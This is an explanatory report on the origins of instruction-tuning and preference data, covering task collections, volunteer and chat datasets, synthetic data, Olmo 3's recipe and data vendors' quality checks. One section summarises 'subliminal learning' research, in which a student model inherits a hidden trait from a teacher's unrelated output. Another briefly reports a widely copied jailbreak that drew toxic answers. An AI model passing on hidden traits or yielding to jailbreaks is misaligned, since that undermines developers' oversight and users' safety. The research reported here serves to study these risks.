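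- Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, commented on the instructions and examples for each task. One of the researchers then used their comments to improve the definitions.

This review was more thorough than most volunteer projects manage, but it mainly covered the instructions. The software could detect repeated records but not wrong answers. The form asked crowdworkers to try a few of the task's inputs, and comparing their answers with the recorded ones would have been a reasonable spot check, but Wang and colleagues only describe using the form to improve the instructions. Crowdworkers did not review the 576 non-English tasks, more than a third of the total, because good reviewers for them were hard to find.

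Checking the answers might have been more feasible than the collection's size suggests. Wang and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters stopped improving beyond about 64 records per task. At one minute per record, a reviewer could read 64 records from each of the 757 English-track training tasks in about 800 hours, whereas all 5 million would take about 40 years of full-time work. However, in the smaller set, each bad record the reviewer missed would make up a larger share of its task. Wan and colleagues later used this collection for their poisoning experiments.

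### How Flan 2022 merged the earlier collections

Google's researchers then combined the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with datasets for reasoning, dialogue and programming to make Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. By the paper's count, 1,556 of the tasks, or about 85%, come from Super-NaturalInstructions, but it warns that projects define a task differently.

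As a result, a file that a student submitted for a university course could end up in the training data of Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Google decided what went into Flan 2022, but the only outside review of much of the material was the earlier one on GitHub. Longpre and colleagues focus on which mixture of data works best, and refer readers to a previous Google paper for how the researchers collected the data.

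They trained a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each collection and tested each copy without worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training collection | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
| P3 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
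| FLAN (2021) | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 10.4 |

Super-NaturalInstructions had far more tasks than the 2021 FLAN collection but did worst on both tests. Factors other than the number of tasks clearly matter, and Longpre and colleagues caution that adding more tasks from one source may stop helping. The mixture made a large difference. The Flan 2022 model scored 50.3 on MMLU, but only 41.7 without reversed tasks and 45.4 without careful balancing between sources.

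### Who made the underlying records

The people who wrote the text in the datasets had very different reasons for doing so. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled SNLI's sentence pairs. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, they wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. The IMDB and Yelp datasets contain reviews that the public posted online, and researchers derived the sentiment labels from the star ratings. If a customer mistakes one star for the top mark, their glowing review gets the label "negative" and can become training data without anyone reading it.

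Besides wrong labels, some old datasets contain shortcuts, which are patterns that let a program score well without doing the task. Wang and colleagues looked for these with a program that copied the answer from a randomly chosen example in the instructions. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order. On the English test tasks the program scored 28.5, far below InstructGPT's 52.1. On the non-English tasks it scored 50.3, almost as high as InstructGPT's 52.8. Many of those tasks probably have only a few possible answers, so guesses often score well.

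Wang and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare answers from the team's own model with the recorded ones, on ten records from each of 60 tasks. The workers rated the model's answer at least as good as the recorded one 77% of the time. That figure includes ties, so we can't tell from it how many of the recorded answers were wrong.

### What an audit of licences and sources found

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and under what terms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited the provenance of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, including Flan 2022. The team included lawyers and machine learning researchers. For each dataset, annotators searched the paper, the GitHub repository and the pages on dataset-sharing sites for a licence that the makers had attached to the data itself.

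The sharing sites were unreliable sources of licence information. GitHub gave no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the auditors did their own search, only 31% were still without one. The sites also made terms look less restrictive than they were in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, including cases where a site omitted a restrictive licence.

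Some of these errors could get a company into legal trouble. The auditors found 432 datasets that their makers had restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of them as available for commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on the data. The auditors relied on the licences that dataset makers reported, and a maker who had copied text from elsewhere may not have had the right to license it.

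The original text was hard to trace too. Large collections tend to cite the papers behind their datasets rather than the places the text came from, so volunteers went through about 500 papers by hand. They found that 22% of the datasets drew on online encyclopedias, mostly Wikipedia, 16% on social media, and 7% on web pages that the makers hadn't identified. Academic organisations had helped make 69% of the datasets and industry labs 21%, but Mahari and colleagues note that these organisations had often only downloaded and compiled other people's writing.

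This limits what a developer could do after finding a harmful record in one of these collections. The audit could help identify the dataset and the institution that published it, but not the crowdworker, reviewer or forum user who wrote the record.

### Why OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT

Many of the audited datasets cover tasks with short, checkable answers. About 36% involve question answering and 30% text classification, while only 4% involve creative writing. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, and Ouyang and colleagues cite this mismatch as one reason InstructGPT did so well against models trained on task collections. They add that public datasets seldom contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

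For that comparison, OpenAI trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Its labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time.

InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, which the other two models hadn't. A fairer test of the data is a comparison with the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations, covering fewer than 13,000 prompts. The FLAN-trained model won 30% of the time against that version and the T0-trained model 27%, so the demonstrations had served OpenAI's purposes better than a million converted records.

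The qualification "for OpenAI's purposes" matters because the test used the company's own prompts and labelers. Ouyang and colleagues did help the rival models somewhat by choosing the version of each that scored highest with OpenAI's reward model. Wang and colleagues in effect ran the reverse test, on 119 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that they had kept out of training. Their 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, against 52.1 for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. ROUGE-L favours answers worded like the reference, so an assistant loses points for putting a correct answer in a friendly sentence.

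Each group's model outperformed the other's on the kind of request it was trained for. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to need both kinds of data.

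## What do volunteers, shared chats and other models contribute to open datasets?

In early 2023, researchers who wanted to train an open assistant could use the task collections, but they had nothing like OpenAI's customer prompts or paid labelers. They instead gathered conversations from volunteers, a company's employees, people's chats with existing assistants, and models that wrote both the requests and the answers. Volunteers and employees wrote the answers themselves. In the chat datasets, a model wrote the answers, so contributors controlled their requests but could influence the answers only indirectly.

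*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares six of these datasets and uses OpenAI's moderation model to find toxic messages in them. The table uses the paper's figures, except for OpenAssistant's size, which comes from its developers.

| Dataset | Size | Requests from | Answers from | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers | 0.53% |
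| Dolly | 15,011 exchanges | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 0.00% |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Visitors to a free website | 25 different models | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | Visitors to a free website | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.05% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 exchanges | A model | A model | 0.01% |

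### How OpenAssistant's volunteers built conversations

OpenAssistant was a public project in which more than 13,500 volunteers did the kind of work that OpenAI paid its labelers for. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explains that the project's website split the work into small tasks, so that nobody had to write a whole conversation and a conversation could continue after a volunteer lost interest.

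Through those tasks, volunteers built up a message tree. The tree starts with one request, such as how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and branches wherever volunteers write different replies to the same message.

1. Three other volunteers review the request for spam and unsuitable content, because everything else in the tree depends on it. Writing requests was such a popular task that a lottery decided which ones the project would continue.
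2. Volunteers playing the assistant write up to two replies. One might suggest freezing the wax and scraping it off, and the other ironing it through paper.
3. Three volunteers check each reply. They mark spam, personal information, hate speech and sexual content, and may also rate the reply on five-point scales for things like quality, politeness and harmlessness.
4. A volunteer playing the user continues each branch, perhaps by asking whether the method is safe for wool. The tree grows in this way to about nine messages, and at most five levels.
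5. Three volunteers rank the competing replies.

These numbers are the settings given in the paper, and the project changed them over time. Any path from the opening request down to a later message is a conversation a developer can train on, so one tree yields several conversations with the same beginning.

The project combined the three rankings into one by treating them as votes and counting how often each reply beat each of the others. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C three times, and A beats B twice. The software accepts the most lopsided results first and skips any later result that would create a loop (A above B, B above C, C above A). There is no loop in this example, so the final order is A, B, C.

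OpenAssistant had three opinions where OpenAI mostly had one. But its volunteers ranked each other's writing, whereas OpenAI's labelers ranked text written by a model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference is partly why reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had InstructGPT.

Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contained only an opening request, and only 10,968 were complete when the project published its data. The developers recommend the complete trees, which hold 92,365 messages, for most training.

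### How the volunteers policed each other

Volunteers earned points for finishing tasks and competed on leaderboards. The project held back many of the points for a reply until others had rated it, and deducted points if they called it spam. Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and negative labels. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Software also deleted any reply with more than four red flags.

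To see whether moderation worked, Kilcher and colleagues scored 74,781 messages with Detoxify, a program that detects toxic text. The volunteer moderators had removed 3,422 of them. The removed messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97%, against 0.57% for those that stayed, and the other kinds of toxicity showed a similar gap. So the volunteers tended to remove the more toxic messages. The test doesn't measure how many bad messages they missed, and Detoxify would give a low score to a polite reply with a false answer.

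Some volunteers also pasted in answers from ChatGPT, which the guidelines forbade. The developers banned the people they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". The search would miss an answer if the volunteer had deleted the phrase first, and Kilcher and colleagues accept that some of ChatGPT's text probably ended up in the dataset.

"OpenAssistant Conversations" doesn't describe any check on who the volunteers were. Requiring three reviews protects well against one careless reader, but much less well if one person can open three accounts. A small number of enthusiasts also wrote a large share of the messages. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26.

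Databricks, a data and AI company, had its own employees write Dolly 15k, so it knows who the contributors were. The dataset is entirely in English, and each record has just one request and one answer. It is the smallest dataset in the table, which suggests that the main drawback of relying on employees is how little data they can produce. Other developers quickly began training models on it. OpenAssistant's developers, for example, mixed 14,250 of its records into the training data for one of their models.

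### Chats that people were having anyway

ShareGPT consists of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Researchers used it in 2023 to train Vicuna, one of the first well-regarded open chatbots. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rank it among the best datasets for instruction tuning. People probably shared the conversations they were pleased with, which may be why so few of the messages are toxic.

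Zheng and colleagues collected their dataset from April to August 2023 through a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Their visitors had to accept a consent agreement and then a second confirmation before they could type anything.

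Neither site required an account, so the researchers counted users by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They found 210,479 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 204,736 for WildChat. These counts are rough because a family may share one address and one person may have several. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. They published the addresses only as hashes, scrambled codes that still let researchers link conversations from the same address.

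Both teams used software to look for personal information. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained it, while Zhao and colleagues removed only the names, phone numbers and similar details. Neither team describes having people read each conversation, which would hardly have been possible with a million of them. Both teams deliberately kept toxic conversations so that safety researchers could study them.

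Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical messages that may have been submitted in bulk by scripts rather than typed by people having conversations. The problem seems to have got worse in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of assistants changes over time, reports huge late spikes in the daily number of conversations and addresses, and leaves out all data from September 2024 onwards.

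### How much of the chat data is toxic

The share of WildChat messages classed as toxic depends on the program used to detect toxicity. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one program had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the 10.46% figure is probably more accurate. Of the user messages that OpenAI's model flagged, 88.5% were sexual. At least one program flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's messages.

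Zheng and colleagues found that a moderation model had flagged at least one message in 54,427 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, or about 5%. They expect the true number of harmful conversations to be higher because they saw many that the model missed.

These percentages don't measure how ordinary people use assistants. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that visitors to the LMSYS site were there to probe and compare models, and that they tended to try hostile and explicit prompts early on. In WildChat, a few people account for much of the misuse. Users from 211 addresses sent one widely copied jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) 3,903 times, and it drew a toxic answer 62% of the time. Chat users thus influence the answers indirectly, through prompts that can often get the model to write something it shouldn't.

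Even so, the raw data makes a reasonable training set. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an early portion of WildChat without curating it further. On MT-bench, a test scored by GPT-4, the model got 6.35 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna and 7.94 for GPT-3.5.

In a more informative comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on 45,000 conversations in which OpenAI's or Anthropic's models had answered, and another on 39,000 in which open models had answered and users had voted for the answer. The first scored higher on MT-bench (6.03 against 5.86) and, by a wider margin, on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects (47.7 against 45.0). Users' votes evidently didn't make up for weaker answers. The researchers conclude that developers could do well by picking good requests from the dataset and having a better model answer them, which is roughly what developers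 now do.

### When a model writes the requests as well

A cheaper option is to have a model generate most of the data instead of collecting it from users. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example, and used GPT-3 to generate the rest.

At each step, the researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. This worked badly for classification, because GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. So for classification tasks the researchers had it write the labels first and then an input to fit each one.

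Software then kept a new instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the pool (a ROUGE-L score below 0.7). It also dropped instructions with words like "image" or "graph", which a text model couldn't handle, and records where the same input had two different answers. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

That filter doesn't check whether answers are correct. To estimate how many were, one of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each.

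| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

If that sample is typical, about 35,000 of the answers are wrong. But the sample is small, and its only reader was judging their own team's work, so the true error rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

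Training on this data nonetheless raised GPT-3's score on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9, in a test that gave no worked examples. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 trained on a sample of the T0 data scored 37.9, even though dozens of volunteers had written templates for that collection. Wang and colleagues think that partly wrong examples still help because they show the model the form of a request and a response. Since a model can score well despite such errors, a developer can't rely on benchmark scores to reveal that much of the training data is wrong.

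When a teacher model writes the data, far fewer people are involved, but each has more influence. Each of the 175 starting tasks would appear in about 3.4% of the prompts that asked GPT-3 for new instructions, assuming the researchers sampled them evenly. A bad starting task could therefore shape hundreds of new ones, whereas a labeler who wrote one bad demonstration for InstructGPT spoiled one record in thousands. The people who choose the filter decide which data to discard, and those who trained the teacher have influenced every answer.

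Researchers at Stanford used the same method to make Alpaca in 2023, but, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes, their teacher model was text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. Alpaca therefore probably picked up some of the preferences of OpenAI's labelers, although nobody at Stanford had hired them or read their instructions.

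### What a student model picks up from its teacher

A model trained on another assistant's answers may inherit traits that are easy to see, such as claiming to be that assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists filters for such traits. The developers removed answers that mentioned other companies' models or their cutoff dates. They also removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, presumably because the teacher models for that data included the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

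Filters like these depend on the trait being visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't show it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of the sequence 845, 778, 982. When they trained a student model on this output, the student sometimes expressed enthusiasm for cats too when asked about its favourite animal.

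Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it the same year, so it isn't limited to one company's models.

There are at least two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Cloud and colleagues didn't see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Alpaca's developers trained a Llama model on text from an OpenAI model, so a hidden trait probably wouldn't have passed between them in this way, though false answers and turns of phrase certainly could. Second, the title of the 2026 paper claims that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of training that takes less compute, leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of added numbers. If that is right, developers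 who retrain the whole model have less to worry about. The claim is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models.

### What is in a current open recipe

*Olmo 3* lists the sources of its post-training data and how many prompts came from each. The table groups the 2,152,112 prompts that the developers used for the supervised training of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday chat.

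| Source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and reasoning problems that a program can check | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Coding | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| WildChat | 302,406 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Using tools such as web search | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 136,833 | 6.4% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Aya, a multilingual dataset | 99,987 | 4.6% |
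| FLAN | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| OpenAssistant | 7,132 | 0.3% |
| Other | 5,069 | 0.2% |

The listed sources still include two of the crowd-sourced datasets that began in 2023, WildChat and OpenAssistant, but not Dolly, ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M or Alpaca. The developers don't give a reason for each omission, though they did exclude data with non-commercial or unclear licences.

WildChat's users now contribute little beyond their requests. Olmo 3's developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, they had DeepSeek R1 write new answers to both the WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts. This discarded the replies that OpenAssistant's volunteers had written, reviewed and ranked. Models also wrote much of the tool-use data, including the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the output of imaginary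 tools in about 200,000 examples.

Models have also largely replaced people in comparing answers. Olmo 3's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. For many of the pairs, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write one answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model write the other, and counted the larger model's answer as better. This method needs no labelers, though the larger model will sometimes be wrong where the smaller one is right. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged a set of answers and the developers used the worst as the rejected answer. Larger models write longer answers and GPT judges rate longer answers higher, so the developers limited the difference in length within each pair for chat prompts.

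Requests from real users still seem hard to replace. In a test on an older Olmo model, the developers added one source at a time to a base of 100,000 examples. Adding WildChat raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by a model, from 5.8 to 19.2, while no other source raised it above 6.8. WildChat's advantage was much smaller on the average of all the tests (30.9, against 30.7 for data on following precise instructions).

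Real users' hobbies can also skew a dataset. The Allen Institute's developers drew on the larger WildChat release for their reinforcement learning prompts, and they counted the fictional characters in a draft set of 57,819 general prompts. Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times. Only two other names appeared more than 60 times. The simplest explanation is that a few devoted fans, who presumably meant no harm, asked for a great many stories and made the game far more prominent in the data than the developers intended.

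The developers released the same supervised and DPO data and have reused it themselves. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a model with a different internal design, reports training the model's Instruct version on identical data. Developers were therefore still training new models in 2026 on requests that volunteers typed into OpenAssistant's website in early 2023.

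## Who produces training data for today's assistants, and how is their work checked?

In open training recipes such as Olmo 3's, models now write most of the answers and judge many of them. The companies behind the leading assistants still buy a great deal of human work, much of it from data vendors, which recruit people, give them tasks and sell the results. Vendors used to pay people mainly to rate chatbot answers. They now also pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write the tests that answers must pass. Vendors check this work in several ways, most of which catch carelessness better than dishonesty.

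### From the AI company to the contractor

The best-known vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. An AI company orders a certain kind of data, the vendor divides the order into projects, and contractors do the tasks, sometimes on a platform with a different name. Scale runs Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge runs DataAnnotation.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, whom the article calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles that promised copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer asked about her CV. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing requests to a chatbot,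 ideal answers and lists of criteria. Other people then reviewed their work. Managers called the AI company "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for.

Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors the year before, 80% of them in the US. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

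A data vendor learns a lot about what its customers want their next models to do, so AI companies have reason to care who owns it. In June 2025 Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. Days later, OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2025) that it was phasing out its work with Scale, though it said the phase-out had already begun and Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. Google stopped working with Scale too.

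Two years earlier, Meta had explained why it preferred vendors to public data. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a family of open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues write that many public instruction datasets lacked variety and quality, particularly for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples, used answers ordered through vendors instead and got notably better results. They stopped collecting these demonstrations after 27,540.

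Meta still had to check the data it bought from vendors. Touvron and colleagues found that models differed markedly depending on which vendor had supplied the data. They also compared 180 human-written answers with the trained model's own and found that the model's were often about as good. This persuaded them to have annotators spend more of their time comparing answers, and Meta collected over a million of these comparisons.

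### From rating answers to writing the test

Comparisons helped make chatbots fluent and agreeable, but Dzieza describes a growing worry in the industry that chatbots trained this way sounded clever without being reliable enough for serious work. Programming was an exception, because code can be tested by running it. Financial analyses and advertisements can't be tested that way, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests for this kind of work.

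Such a test is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to one particular task should meet. The work around it takes several forms:

- Some contractors write the task. Customers often want "stumpers", requests that their current model gets wrong.
- Some write the reference answer, which workers call a golden output. It is a demonstration, like those that OpenAI's labelers wrote for InstructGPT, but may take hours. They may also have to explain each step in the manner of a chatbot reasoning to itself.
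- Some write the rubric, and others grade the rubrics.
- Some use a finished rubric to score a chatbot's answers.

The most elaborate projects start with what Mercor calls world-building. A team of lawyers, bankers or consultants gets its own email accounts and calendars and acts out the work of a firm, producing a hundred or more documents. In one example, a fictional mining company considers going into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with new rubrics and reference answers. A mistake in the original documents could therefore end up in many tasks, written by people who never met the person who made it.

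### How a rubric becomes a training score

Suppose the request is, "Here are my bakery's accounts. Can I afford to buy a £6,000 oven in March?" An accountant might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Includes the tax bill due in April | 4 |
| Concludes that the bakery would run out of money in April | 3 |
| Suggests a workable alternative, such as leasing an oven | 2 |
| Takes fewer than 300 words | 1 |
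| Uses a figure that isn't in the accounts | −5 |

The most an answer can earn is 10 points, so

> score = points earned / 10

A short answer that includes the tax bill and reaches the right conclusion, but suggests no alternative, scores 0.8. A cheerful 200-word answer that omits the tax bill and recommends the oven scores 0.1. An answer that gets everything else right but includes a made-up sales figure scores 0.5.

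During training, developers can have another model decide which of a rubric's criteria each answer meets. The resulting score replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, describes this method and another in which the judging model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

A rubric makes the standard explicit, which is an advantage over a ranking without reasons. But one person's mistake in a rubric can affect training many times. Suppose the accountant misreads the accounts and writes that a good answer should conclude the bakery *can* afford the oven. The careful answer now scores 0.5 and the careless one 0.4. The gap has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.1, and it will be this small every time the model attempts the task in training. By contrast, a careless ranking in InstructGPT's data affected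 at most the 36 pairs from one prompt.

### What each check can catch

Vendors and their customers combine several kinds of check.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | People without the necessary knowledge or language | People who cheat on the test or stop trying after it |
| Hidden questions with known answers | Random clicking, carelessness, misunderstood instructions | People who recognise the questions, or who lie only about other subjects |
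| Several judgements per item | One rater's slips | Mistakes the raters have in common |
| Review by more senior workers | Faults that a reader can see in the work | Plausible errors outside the reviewer's knowledge |
| Activity monitoring | Inflated hours, some pasted text | Wrong answers typed at a normal speed |

**Entry tests.** Mercor screens applicants with AI interviews tailored to their fields, and its staff review the interviews. Bianet, which interviewed data workers about conditions on these platforms, says the AI interviewers also analyse speech, including hesitations and words per minute. A fluent speaker may well do better than a more knowledgeable one. Bianet also reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Applicants with doctorates complained on Reddit that they couldn't see why some people got in and others didn't. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, describes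 a writing job for which Outlier required a degree from a highly ranked university, a background check, a short video interview and an exam.

**Questions with known answers.** The vendor mixes in items that its staff have already answered. Suppose a rater chooses between two answers and gets 20 of these items in a week. A careful rater who is wrong 5% of the time will miss about one, while a rater clicking at random will miss about ten. The method works less well for rubrics and long reference answers, since two good ones can look different. A rater who lied only about one car manufacturer, for example, would pass unless one of the known-answer items involved that manufacturer.

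Good reviewers can explain mistakes as well as reject work, but they need time to do it. In an essay that Longreads recommends, the screenwriter Fowler describes typing rubrics into an online table and waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. She worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, so she seldom had long to learn what each customer wanted.

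**Monitoring.** On the Mercor projects that Dzieza describes, software called Insightful tracked what workers did on their computers and prompted them to confirm they were still working if they hadn't typed for a few minutes. Companies said they needed such software to record hours and prevent cheating, which mostly meant using AI. One worker, Chris, was afraid of losing his place on the project, so he turned the software off while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the time limit, and finished the work unpaid. If many workers do this, the vendor's records will understate how long tasks take, and managers may set the next limit too low.

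### How far do three judgements reduce errors?

Suppose that raters answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chatbot's answer includes the April tax bill, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. The vendor asks three of them and goes with the majority. The result is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

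The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, at three times the cost. With five raters it falls to about 0.9%.

This calculation assumes that the raters make mistakes independently. If all three paste the question into the same chatbot, which is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate stays at 10%. If they do so for only half the questions, it is 6.4%. Three independent raters would all agree on about 73% of the questions, but three who copied every answer would agree on all of them, so a vendor that judged quality by agreement would give the copied answers a perfect score.

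Collusion has a similar effect. A person who controls two of the three accounts answering a question decides the outcome. If he controls 10% of all accounts and the vendor assigns questions at random, he will have a majority on about 2.8% of questions, by the same arithmetic. He could get a majority on many more if workers chose their own tasks. On Katya's second Mercor project, managers announced new tasks in Slack and people raced to claim them before they ran out.

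### Do raters agree with the people who hired them?

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. They picked workers mainly by reading samples of their writing, and didn't filter them by how well they judged the replies. The researchers later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

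Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. InstructGPT's screened labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is not quite the same measurement. A disagreement isn't always the crowdworker's mistake, because two replies may be nearly equal in quality or the researcher may have unusual tastes. Anthropic still trained a useful assistant on this data, so a reward model can evidently learn from many noisy judgements. But with agreement at 63%, a dishonest rater would be even harder to spot than among InstructGPT's labelers.

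### How many workers use language models?

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they studied had used a language model to do their task. They had paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise extracts from medical research papers. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text instead of typing it, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from a model's.

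That estimate is rough because it comes from only 44 workers and a single task. Chatbots also summarise quickly and well, so workers were probably more tempted to use one than they would be in a task that asks them to click on the better of two answers. But in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up from the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues got a similar figure of about 30% when they gave workers no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were generally good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries left out more of the essential information.

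These experiments predate the current market for expert data, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable measurement for that market. Dzieza describes one retail specialist who had to write requests for analytics dashboards that a model would fail to fulfil. The time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3½. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it, and then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI. If it did, she had the chatbot make it sound more human. Vendors' staff told Dzieza that filtering out AI-generated work was a constant battle.

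Vendors forbid AI text even though developers deliberately train on a lot of it. A developer who generates synthetic data knows which model wrote it and can choose a good one, but a customer who pays for an accountant's rubric wants a standard that doesn't depend on the output of existing models. If the accountant gets the rubric from a chatbot that always leaves out tax bills, the finished assistant may learn to leave them out too, and a reviewer who uses the same chatbot may not notice.

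### Time limits and unclear instructions

The specialist's story and a larger survey both suggest that time pressure can damage data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union for Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those who had a time estimate for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are workers' own reports, gathered by organisations that campaign on their behalf, and nobody checked the work itself for errors. Some of the workers rate search results rather than chatbots.

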